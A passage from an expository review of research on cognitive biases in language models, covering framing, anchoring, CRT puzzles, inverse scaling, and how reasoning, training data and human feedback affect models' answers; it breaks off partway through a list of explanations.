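The published prompt also labels the certain option B in both versions. A model that always answered B, whatever the question said, would appear perfectly rational. Similarly, base davinci showed no human-like decoy effect because it nearly always chose the last product. If the older models favored options for their label or position, some of the decline in rational answers could mean that newer models had begun to respond to the content of the question.

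### Instructions to be rational

Bini and colleagues tried to correct the biases by giving the models a role. Telling a model in one sentence to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor instead lowered the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions, with no clear change on the belief questions. These effects are small compared with the differences between models.

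For the three preference questions taken from research on gains and losses, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor sentence, but this produced no clear improvement. When they instead added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and a warning not to make the same mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. They suggest that too much information got in the way. The models may also have copied the human pattern that the summary described.

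The scoring may have hidden some benefit of the four-step procedure. The procedure included an instruction to use a utility function in which each extra dollar counts for less. A model that followed this instruction could reasonably turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, but that refusal would count as irrational under the study's scoring.

### Eighteen biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

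Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2023), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested more biases on fewer models. They began with ChatGPT in early 2023, then ran 18 tests on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asking each question 30 times. According to the published abstract, GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with well-defined mathematical solutions but more biased on problems of preference, a split like the one Bini and colleagues found.

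GPT-4 avoided most of the calculation errors that GPT-3.5 still made. It solved all three original CRT puzzles every time, while GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7. In another problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. A person who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because healthy people with false positives far outnumber the sick. Nearly half of a group at Harvard Medical School had answered 95%, but GPT-4 always answered correctly.

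GPT-4 used a constant interest rate to value delayed payments, whereas GPT-3.5 often asked for less than $15 later in exchange for giving up $15 now. Neither model showed strong evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing with a bad project because of money already spent.

Some biases survived the change of model. Both versions usually committed the Linda fallacy when they had to rank eight statements about Linda, and both were overconfident about their answers. Several other biases grew:

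- **Certainty.** GPT-4 chose safe options much more often than GPT-3.5. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be*, the researchers write that its preference for certainty was stronger than people's.
- **Confirmation.** On Wason's cards, GPT-4 chose the cards that could confirm the rule and neglected the one that could refute it. GPT-3.5 made this mistake less often.
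- **Coin tosses.** When people invent a random series of heads and tails, they switch between the two too often. The correlation between one toss and the next should be about zero. It was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4.
- **Ownership.** GPT-4 almost always advised against paying $2 for a raffle ticket, but it always advised an owner to keep the same ticket rather than sell it for $2. GPT-3.5's advice hardly depended on who owned the ticket.

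The card and coin-toss results do not fit the split described in the paper's abstract. The card problem has a correct answer and a fair coin has known statistical properties, yet GPT-4 did worse than its predecessor on both. Anton Ovchinnikov, one of the researchers, says in INFORMS's *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025) that AI "nails it" when a decision has a clear right answer. His claim holds for the disease problem but not for the card problem.

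Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved the same card problem in all 100 trials. They may have used a later version of the model. They say it could read images and take in 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) at once, which matches GPT-4 Turbo, released by OpenAI in late 2023. If so, the error may have disappeared within months, though different instructions could also explain the result.

### Standard and business wording

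Chen and colleagues rewrote every problem in two business settings, one about inventory and purchasing and the other about operations more generally. One version replaces a loaded gun with a supplier who is late two-thirds of the time. If the models had merely memorized the famous problems, their answers should have changed when the story changed.

The published abstract reports a notable level of consistency across the settings. This fairly describes GPT-4's answers to the disease-test problem, which were correct in all three settings. In all three, GPT-4 also assigned higher values to things when it owned them, although the effect was smaller in the operations version.

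Preferences about risk were much less stable. Chen and colleagues offered GPT-4 a choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. It took the certain money when the choice was a plain gamble or between suppliers, but took the risk when the choice was whether to invest in new infrastructure. When choosing between known and unknown odds, it preferred the known odds in the standard and operations versions but the unknown odds in the inventory version.

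GPT-3.5 varied even more. In the disease problem with 600 lives at stake, it chose the certain program 90% of the time. It chose certainty 43% of the time when a strike threatened 600 units of production, and only 7% of the time when 600 units of sales were at stake. A different setting can justify a different choice, since losing a sale is not like losing a life. But when results vary this much, one story is weak evidence of a model's general attitude to risk.

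Within each setting, neither model clearly changed its choice when the wording changed from gains to losses, and GPT-4 favored the certain option with both wordings. Thirty answers per version are better evidence than the single answers in which Talboy and Fuller saw GPT-4 reverse its choice, but they do not rule out a small effect.

### Forty thousand trials

*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a study published by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, used far larger samples, with 1,000 trials in each condition. The researchers ran six preregistered experiments on the same June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and told the models to act as research participants.

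Three of the experiments tested judgment: anchoring, the Linda problem and the availability heuristic (judging something to be common because examples come easily to mind). The other three tested preferences: framing, ownership, and a tendency to value a bargain for its own sake. GPT-3.5 showed a statistically clear bias in four of the six and GPT-4 in all six, though GPT-4's biases were often smaller.

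Bias increased most on judgment tasks. GPT-3.5 gave the biased answer in 8.5% of trials on the Linda problem, and GPT-4 gave it in 98.7%. On availability, the rate rose from 19% to 93.2%. These increases are evidence against the idea that newer models simply became more accurate on questions with a right answer.

The question in the anchoring experiment, how often the stock market had gone up in the past, has a right answer. GPT-4's estimates shifted away from the anchor, while people's shift toward it. This is still a mistake, because an irrelevant number changed the estimate. GPT-3.5 showed a similar reversal on ownership. The researchers argue that such biases probably did not come from human text, because training on it should have produced biases in the same direction as people's.

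In the framing trials, GPT-4 chose the risky option only 3.43% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose it 84.93% of the time. If the gain and loss versions had equal numbers of trials, GPT-4's rates of risky choice in the two versions differed by at most about seven percentage points, even if every risky choice came from the same version. The gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment was 50 points. With thousands of trials, even a small framing effect can be statistically significant.

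### When a preference is an error

Risk aversion is not an error, but the studies score it inconsistently. Bini and colleagues count a model's choices as rational only if it takes the certain option in both the gain and the loss version. Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4 with a chooser who cares only about average payoffs, so they call it irrational when GPT-4 chooses a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000.

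GPT-4 also preferred a certain loss of $3,000 to an 80% chance of losing $4,000, a choice Chen and colleagues call rational. A cautious person would choose both the certain gain and the certain loss, as GPT-4 did. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss, so GPT-4's stronger preference for certainty made it less like people in this test, and arguably more coherent.

The bet in Bini and colleagues' study raises the same difficulty. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of their total wealth *w*. They should turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 if

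(*w* + 110)(*w* − 100) < *w*²

which simplifies to *w* < 1,100. Someone with $1,000 in the world can therefore refuse the bet without violating expected utility theory. Refusing is harder to justify for a wealthy person, to whom $100 makes little difference, but the question does not say how wealthy the chooser is. *Rationality Check!* (2025), a set of tests for language models, likewise includes attitudes to risk and to waiting in its rationality score. A score of this kind can penalize a model for having a preference, even if the preference is perfectly stable.

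GPT-4's advice about the raffle ticket, by contrast, was inconsistent. It advised against buying the ticket for $2, which implies that the ticket is worth no more than $2, but it also advised an owner not to sell at that price, which implies that the ticket is worth no less. The ticket had a 2.08% chance of winning $70, so it was worth about $1.46 on average. Someone who likes raffles could defend keeping the ticket, but that person should also be willing to buy one for $2.

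The trip to save $5 is similar, because the shopper spends the same total and saves the same amount for the same drive in both versions. The choices about waiting are a little easier to defend, since a person may need cash today. But someone who now prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and who would always take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, will change their mind on day 30.

The urn question is weaker evidence than it looks. Strictly preferring the known urn both when red wins and when black wins implies that the unknown urn has less than an even chance of giving red and less than an even chance of giving black, which cannot both be true. But the prompt did not let a model say that the urns were equally good, so a model that thought so could pick the known urn both times without contradicting itself.

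Three of the six questions show the clearer inconsistencies: gains and losses, the $5 saving, and waiting for money. Each of the four large models gave mostly human-like answers to at least two of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all three. These three questions alone therefore still provide evidence that the models had inconsistent preferences. The evidence that inconsistency grew is weaker, because the overall trend also includes the bet and the urns, which are less clear cases.

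Anchoring on a question of fact is an error, because two different estimates of the same quantity cannot both be right. In Bini and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B gave the human-like anchored answer in every trial, and Claude 3 Opus gave it in 57% of trials. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro never gave it.

### How much the distinction explains

The distinction between beliefs and preferences explains part of the two camps' disagreement, since a model can solve CRT puzzles and still show the certainty effect that Itzhak and colleagues measured. But it does not explain belief bias, which GPT-4 still showed in their tests, or the fallacies that Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found, because those problems also have right answers.

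Some biases of preference did not persist either. GPT-4 made consistent choices about waiting for money in studies by Bini and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and it showed little or no framing effect in the disease problem.

Whether a question makes the necessary method obvious may matter more. In their preprint, Chen and colleagues observe that ChatGPT did well on explicitly mathematical problems and worse when a problem was complicated, ambiguous or implicit. For their test of availability, GPT-4 had to calculate how many ways a bus could make a given number of stops on a route with ten stations. A standard formula gives the answer, and GPT-4 was almost always correct. But the same version of GPT-4 was almost always biased in the Wharton experiment on availability.

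GPT-4's accuracy on the Linda problem may also depend on how the problem is presented. Bini and colleagues asked only whether "bank teller" or "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" was more probable, and GPT-4 was always right. Chen and colleagues placed those two statements among six others, where the logical relation is easier to miss, and GPT-4 usually ranked them wrongly. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4, which could also explain the difference.

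### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cast doubt on the idea that better models have more human-like preferences. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 360 people. They varied the order of the options and whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses.

The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and framing and order hardly affected their choices. The choices of the leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always maximizes the average payoff. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5, and framing and order strongly affected their choices.

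Conversational models did not closely match people's choices either. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices, and people were considerably less sensitive to gain and loss wording than these models were. Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for general claims, but the gap between the groups is large and suggests that the trend Bini and colleagues found among models from 2023 and 2024 did not extend to reasoning models.

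Jev solved nearly all the CRT puzzles but was still sensitive to framing, although its choices seldom showed it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), it almost always chose the certain option on a framing problem. In the loss version, where people tend to gamble, it chose the risky option in only 15 of 500 trials, all of them when that option came first. In an edited version, it chose the certain option in all 1,000 trials across both descriptions. But the probabilities it assigned to the options shifted strongly with the wording. In the edited version, describing the outcomes as losses lowered the risky option's probability by about 11 percentage points on average, the opposite of the human tendency.

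Some biases of preference remain in models that reason. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that letting models think before answering made their choices more consistent with the axioms of expected utility. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose almost entirely by average payoff and gave losses little or no extra weight, but it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones. Since the researchers matched the average payoffs, this preference could again be a way of breaking ties.

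Tak and colleagues also found the reverse of the human ownership effect. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which mainly causes them to miss worthwhile trades. A model with the opposite tendency would pay more for an item than it would sell it for, so a trader could profit by selling it the item and buying it back for less.

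## Why the puzzle errors disappeared

Preference biases changed unevenly from one model to the next, but performance on the CRT puzzles and semantic illusions improved suddenly and by a large amount. Researchers have suggested four causes, several of which could be true at once: the newer models write out their reasoning, their training data may have included similar puzzles, some of them are larger, and OpenAI extended its use of human feedback. Hagendorff and colleagues tested the first two by changing the prompts. The evidence on size and human feedback comes mostly from comparisons between models.

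### Written reasoning

Left to answer in their own way, ChatGPT wrote out some reasoning for 97% of the CRT puzzles and GPT-4 for 85%. Text-davinci-003 replied with a phrase or a single sentence. One puzzle concerns a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. Text-davinci-003 answered that the cave would be half full in "30 days". ChatGPT's answer, which Hagendorff and colleagues print in their preprint, calls the original number of bats *P*, so that the full cave holds 2⁶⁰ × *P*, and then looks for the day *n* on which it is half full:

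½ × 2⁶⁰ × *P* = 2ⁿ × *P*
*n* = 60 + log₂(½) = 60 − 1 = 59

This is a roundabout way of going back one day, but the equation was already in the text when ChatGPT gave its answer.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether writing out the steps itself helps by adding the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each puzzle and rerunning text-davinci-003. The model now wrote out steps every time. Its intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%. Atypical errors rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often chose a poor method or made mistakes in carrying it out. About three in five of the answers that avoided the trap were still wrong.

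A model can therefore stop making human-like errors without becoming accurate. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* describes a similar pattern on a wider set of tasks from research on human biases. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 gave the human-like wrong answer more often than any other model in the study, but only 21.7% of the time.

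The algebra instruction also hints that plain subtraction won't work. A more neutral instruction had less effect. When Hagendorff and Fabi told text-davinci-003 to think step by step, it solved 18% of their puzzles, up from 5%, and still gave the tempting answer to 71%. They used an earlier set of puzzles, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the algebra instruction probably helped partly by naming the right method.

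Hagendorff and colleagues also told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, and both models stopped writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT's accuracy changed by four percentage points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from none to 10%. Text-davinci-003 had solved 5% of the puzzles, so GPT-4 still led it by about 83 points without written reasoning, compared with 90 points with it. On the semantic illusions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 already answered mostly correctly without written reasoning.

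Writing out reasoning while answering thus explains only a small part of the improvement. Written reasoning may have mattered more during training, a possibility the short-answer experiment cannot rule out. Hagendorff and Fabi thought OpenAI had probably tuned both models on step-by-step reasoning in general, and a model that has learned from many worked solutions might then produce the right answer directly.

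### Familiarity with such puzzles

If practice explains the improvement, it should also help an older model. Hagendorff and colleagues tested this by giving text-davinci-003 solved examples of the same type before each question. The table shows the results, along with the effect of a simple warning on the semantic illusions.

| Questions | Added to the prompt | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
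| Machines | 2 solved examples | 2% | 92% |
| Doubling | 7 solved examples | 12% | 92% |
| Prices | 30 solved examples | 0% | 78% |
| Semantic illusions | 10 or more solved examples | 18% | over 64% |
| Semantic illusions | an instruction to check for invalid assumptions | 18% | 54% |

The differences between the puzzle types make sense. A model can solve the machine puzzles by repeating a number from the question and the doubling puzzles by subtracting one. The price puzzles require more arithmetic, but a model can still solve them without understanding the problem. If two items cost *t* together and one costs *d* more than the other, the tempting price for the cheaper item is *t* − *d*, and the correct price is always half of that, so a model could keep calculating the tempting price and then halve it.

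No such formula exists for the semantic illusions, which differ in subject and wording, but a model could still learn from examples that the question itself may be flawed. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people seldom answer a question by disputing it, so a model's training text contains few such replies. The warning to check for invalid assumptions makes the same point in one sentence, and it cut text-davinci-003's intuitive errors on the illusions from 72% to 28%.

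With 45 examples before each question, text-davinci-003 answered 77.5% of Hagendorff and Fabi's 200 questions correctly, almost the same as ChatGPT's 79.5% without examples. The older model therefore reached ChatGPT's level with examples alone, without extra size or training. This makes familiarity a plausible cause, but it does not show that ChatGPT improved in this way.

The researchers' view of how familiar the models were with the puzzles shifted during 2023. In June, Hagendorff and Fabi called it unlikely that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT and GPT-4 on CRT puzzles and semantic illusions. In an article published that October, Hagendorff and colleagues considered it likely that the models had met enough CRT-like tasks in training to answer them without working them out. The two statements are compatible, because a model can meet such puzzles in ordinary web text even if nobody selected them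 for training. The October article considers prior exposure a less likely explanation for the semantic illusions, because they vary so much. It also lists as a limitation that some models may have solved the more formulaic puzzles "from memory".

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's initial training data included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. GPT-4 then solved 92% of the GSM-8K test problems, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Practice on ordinary word problems could well help a model solve the bat-and-ball puzzle, although those problems would not include the puzzle's tempting wrong answer.

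ChatGPT's uneven scores suggest that any practice covered some puzzle types better than others. With solved examples, text-davinci-003 had improved fastest on the machine puzzles and slowest on the price puzzles, but ChatGPT did best on the price puzzles and worst on the machine puzzles. ChatGPT also scored better on machine puzzles worded more like the original CRT, which is consistent with a model that had learned familiar wordings but not the reasoning behind them.

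### New and altered puzzles

In *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, Yax and colleagues describe a separate test for which they wrote new versions of the CRT puzzles and the Linda problem, including a counterpart about a man called Bill. They presented these in the same way to people and to a series of OpenAI models. The oldest models could not give sensible answers, later GPT-3 models tended to make the human errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better than people.

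Yax and colleagues, using their own questions, therefore found the same three stages as Hagendorff and colleagues. They also improved the error-prone models by asking them to think step by step or by showing them a single solved example. Their rewritten problems rule out the possibility that models were simply repeating published answers to published puzzles. The models could still have been familiar with the type of puzzle, because a new puzzle about different objects has the same structure and can be solved with the same formula.

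Yax and colleagues also report that the questions people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models, which suggests that the models' errors arose differently from people's. When the researchers retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the scores had changed, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI sometimes updates a model without announcing it, so the results of a single test may soon be out of date.

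Removing the trap from a puzzle is a more demanding check, because a model that has only learned to avoid the obvious answer, or to halve it, will fail when that answer is correct. Hagendorff and Fabi tested text-davinci-003 on puzzles without the trap, but that model still gave the tempting answers to the originals, so the results do not settle the question. Testing ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have been more informative.

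Jev, the 2026 model that picks from listed options, passed a test of this kind. It solved almost all of Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles and almost all of the control versions in which the tempting answer was right. The listed options may have made the task easier, but listing the correct answer does not by itself stop a model from choosing the tempting one. When Hagendorff and Fabi gave text-davinci-003 a list of answers that included the correct one, it chose correctly on only 12% of the CRT puzzles and chose the tempting answer on 73%.

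Hagendorff and colleagues made all their puzzles public in 2023, however, so any model trained since then may have learned from them. Jev's score on the original puzzles is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning. Its score on the controls is better evidence, because a memorized answer to the original puzzle would be wrong there.

Familiarity with a test does not always remove the error. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports results for recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same tests in English, Hebrew and Russian. On Wason's card task, the models were more accurate than a human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. On questions about how common certain words are, they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, in both the original test and a modified one. The language of the prompt also affected the results.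 A model that fully understood the logic of the card task should do well in Russian too, so ChatGPT's weaker result there hints that its success depended partly on its training text.

### Model size and U-shaped scaling

Language models usually improve at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more data. On some tasks they get worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes.

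One winning task asks a model to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits and offers 94000 and 93786.33. The correct answer is 94000, while 93786.33 is the number rounded to two decimal places. Small models guess, but many larger ones can round to two decimal places and confidently do that instead. McKenzie and colleagues call this easier task a distractor and compare the error to attribute substitution, in which a person replaces a hard question with a similar one they can answer. Psychologists explain the bat-and-ball error in much the same way.

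More training can make this worse because a model learns to predict text, and the wrong answer may be the more likely continuation. In such cases, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models are more confident and consistently choose the wrong option.

The decline sometimes reverses in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 prize tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, accuracy fell and then rose as the models grew, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. On one task accuracy rose throughout, and on the other four it kept falling.

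Their explanation has three stages:

1. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it performs at about the level of chance.
2. A medium-sized model can do the distractor task and does it instead of the real one, so its accuracy falls.
3. A large model can do the real task and ignores the distractor, so its accuracy recovers.

Wei and colleagues call this speculative and did not test it. The recovery was also incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks.

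GPT-4 showed a more striking reversal on a task called hindsight neglect. In one example, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The model must say whether he made the right decision. The answer is no, because the bet loses 0.94 × $50 − 0.06 × $5 = $46.70 on average. The prompt first gives ten solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule, that a decision was right if it turned out well.

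Accuracy on this task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and fell further with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI presents the result as an example of how hard some abilities are to predict and does not explain it. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models, because more than its size may have changed. They could not tell whether OpenAI had tested the base version or one trained with human feedback.

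The CRT results look similar to those of the prize tasks, where accuracy falls and then recovers, except that accuracy on the CRT as a whole was close to zero from the start. Instead, the share of tempting answers rose and then fell. The question format probably explains the difference. A model that does not understand an open question about the price of a ball will almost always get it wrong, so its accuracy has little room to fall. With two options, it would still be right half the time, and its accuracy could drop when it began to follow the distractor. On the machine puzzles, where weak models were often right by luck, accuracy did fall and then recover: babbage did far better than text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 did better than either.

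The three stages therefore describe the CRT results well, but size can explain only part of them. Hagendorff and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model came from further tuning text-davinci-003 for conversation. The two models were probably similar in size, so greater size cannot explain ChatGPT's sudden improvement.

It may have contributed to GPT-4's further gains. Fortune (2023) reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said GPT-4 invented fewer facts partly because it was larger and trained on more data. Hagendorff and Fabi make a similar suggestion about the illusions, because a model that stores more facts is better able to detect a false one.

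Examples and written reasoning can also bring some of the improvement that comes with larger models. A single solved example stopped the steady decline on all four tasks where larger PaLM models had kept getting worse. Another prize task tests a simple logical inference: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John has no dog; therefore John has no pet. People often reject this valid argument, and so did many of the larger models. When Wei and colleagues included one example with its reasoning written out, PaLM models of every size got almost all such questions right.

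Newer models mostly do better when given more room to reason. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize tasks, with prompts that made them reason for longer. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on most tasks and made no difference to any of the models on two. It lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same study, so the problems that mislead models when they reason at length seem to differ from those that misled earlier models as they grew.

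### Human feedback

Text-davinci-003 had already been through RLHF, so human feedback in general cannot explain the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have improved because OpenAI's trainers now wrote both sides of whole conversations. A trainer who plays the assistant may well correct a user's false assumption or work through a calculation in steps, and raters may prefer such answers. This would account for both the new style of ChatGPT's replies and its success on the illusions, but OpenAI has not published the conversations.

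OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF offers some support. On TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with appealing but false answers, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the version with RLHF did much better. When asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, for example, the version with RLHF did not choose the proverb. On the multiple-choice parts of academic and professional exams, the two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average. Human feedback seems to have helped GPT-4 avoid familiar falsehoods without making it better at answering exam questions. However, OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained TruthfulQA questions, so training on those questions may account for some of the gain.

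The semantic illusions are more like TruthfulQA than like an exam, and the CRT puzzles are somewhere in between. McKenzie and colleagues obtained results on five of the prize tasks for GPT-4 and for an early version with RLHF. Both were almost perfect on the inference about John's pet and on simple algebra questions with misleading examples. If the version without the RLHF label was the base model, which McKenzie and colleagues could not confirm in detail, then GPT-4 could avoid some traps before any human feedback.

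Tuning can also make models more likely to give the familiar answer, just as it strengthened several choice biases. In one prize task, the model has to copy a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models tend to correct the mistake. Anthropic's RLHF models and OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 models showed this tendency more strongly, even though both companies had trained them to follow instructions.

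Tuning could still explain the drop in errors, even though a 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues traced models' biases mainly to the first stage of training. In that study, on the certainty effect and one form of belief bias, most models built on OLMo kept their negative scores and most built on T5 kept their positive ones, whichever data the researchers used to tune them. But ChatGPT made far fewer errors than text-davinci-003, and the two probably shared a base model.

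Itzhak and colleagues tuned models with 7 and 11 billion parameters, each on about 350,000 examples of instructions and answers, without human preference data. They did not test the models on the CRT. Their result shows that ordinary instruction data leaves much of a base model's pattern of biases in place, but it does not rule out that tuning aimed at reasoning, or at correcting a user's mistakes, could remove a particular kind of error.

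### What OpenAI did not disclose

The remaining explanations for ChatGPT are training on similar problems and the new training on conversations. These are hard to separate even in principle, because the trainers' conversations may have included such puzzles. For GPT-4, greater size and more training text are also possible causes. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training, so outsiders cannot say how much each contributed.

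In the missing experiment, a researcher would give the 200 questions to GPT-4's base version and to the model after each later stage of training, with and without written reasoning, and would search the training data for similar puzzles. Only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4, but anyone could do it for OLMo, whose training data is public, provided that some version of OLMo can solve the puzzles.

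## Whether losing a human bias means ignoring the wording

GPT-4 mostly gave the right answers to CRT puzzles instead of the tempting ones. A framing problem has no right answer, so a model that no longer reacts like a person may either choose the same option under every description or shift its choice with the description in a direction that people do not. Some models have done the latter, as when GPT-4's estimates moved away from an anchor in the Wharton experiments. Researchers cannot distinguish such a model from one that ignores the wording if they test only for human errors.

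### A score with a direction

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used a score that separates the two. Each problem has a control version and a treatment version, which adds the feature that sways people. The model answers both by choosing a point on a scale with *n* points, and

*s* = *k* × (treatment mean − control mean) / (*n* − 1)

Here *k* is 1 if the bias moves people's answers up the scale and −1 if it moves them down.

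If a model averages 4.0 on the control version and 5.2 on the treatment version, on a scale from 1 to 7, its average has moved 1.2 of a possible 6 points, or 0.20. The model scores +0.20 if the bias moves people up the scale and −0.20 if it moves them down, although its answers depend on the wording equally in both cases.

The score's absolute value shows how far the answers moved, but chance alone can move them. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues used a similar formula to score 20 models and a program that picked its answers at random. The program's average score was 0.00 because its positive and negative shifts canceled out, but the average size of its shifts was 0.54, larger than any real model's. Malberg and colleagues used one answer per version, whereas Kraishan averaged ten, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

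### Six biases in seven models

Kraishan took 30 vignettes about business decisions, five for each of six biases, from the collection that Malberg and colleagues built. The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, each with and without reasoning; DeepSeek's R1 (a reasoning model) and V3 (a conventional one); and GPT-5.1. Each model answered each version of each vignette ten times at temperature 1, for a total of 12,350 calls across the study.

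| Bias | What changes in the treatment version | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | It first asks whether the answer should be above a stated number | +0.163 |
| Framing | It describes a percentage in negative instead of positive terms | −0.336 |
| Escalation of commitment (sticking with one's own failing decision) | It attributes a bad earlier decision to someone else instead of to the model | −0.070 |
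| Confirmation | It tells the model that it has already decided, then asks how many objections are relevant | −0.139 |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | It swaps the positions of a certain gain and a gamble | −0.586 |
| Availability | It adds a recent example of the outcome whose probability the model must estimate | −0.035 |

In all seven models, the average was positive for anchoring and negative for framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion. Availability was close to zero. Only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable once Kraishan treated the five vignettes, not the thousands of answers, as the independent evidence. This was the right choice because all seven models read the same five vignettes, so their agreement cannot show that other vignettes would produce the same result.

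The framing score of −0.336 is large, equal to a shift of about two points on these vignettes' 7-point scale. As Kraishan scored it, the models rated something better when they read about its failures than when they read the same figures as successes, whereas people do the reverse.

Human-like errors faded between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and Kraishan suggests that further training on human preferences may have reversed some of them. For example, models trained to sound rational might have learned to take any gamble with a higher average payoff. Kraishan presents this as a hypothesis. The study did not compare models at different stages of training, so it could not test whether preference training was the cause.

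### The effect of more reasoning

If biases come from quick judgments, reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its closest non-reasoning relative, or with the same model with reasoning off. Across the four families, the average size of the shifts was 0.031 larger with reasoning. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to +0.074, so the study found no reliable difference.

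Kraishan also requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The shifts did not become reliably smaller in any model as the reasoning grew longer. But the amount of reasoning varied much less than the limits. Claude averaged 437 tokens at the lowest limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 at all three, because the service that passed on the requests converted the limits into a single effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit and averaged between 1,300 and 1,620 tokens at every limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that reason for many thousands of tokens.

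Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have reduced anchoring slightly. In Kraishan's test, anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, and with so few vignettes the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

The loss-aversion vignettes make the comparison harder to interpret because they do not test wording. A model that always prefers the gamble chooses one end of the scale in the control version and the other end after the options swap places, so its stable preference gets the most extreme score possible. As in the tests by Itzhak and colleagues, a model that always picks the same position scores zero. If reasoning made a model's preference more consistent, its score on these vignettes would grow, and the study would count it as more biased.

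Nor is it clear that a model maximizing its average payoff would always gamble here. In the test that Malberg and colleagues describe, the choice is between a certain gain of *a* and an even chance of gaining λ*a* or losing *a*, where λ is greater than 2. The gamble's average payoff is

½ × λ*a* − ½ × *a* = (λ − 1)*a* / 2

The gamble's average value is more than *a* only if λ is greater than 3. With λ at 2.5, the gamble is worth 0.75*a* on average, and a model that chose by average value alone would take the certain gain. Differences in λ could be one reason Kraishan's five loss-aversion vignettes gave widely different results.

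### The same vignettes with the opposite result

Malberg and colleagues had reported mostly human-like biases on the full collection, which has 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases. The 20 models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Framing scores were positive in all of them, ranging from 0.10 to 0.55, and anchoring scores were positive in 19. More capable models were not clearly less biased. Only two biases had strongly negative average scores: the preference for keeping things as they are, and the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. In both cases, the models favored change more than people do.

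Kraishan points to three possible reasons for the disagreement:

- Malberg and colleagues took one answer at temperature 0, which can hide or exaggerate a slight change in probabilities. An average of ten sampled answers changes more gradually.
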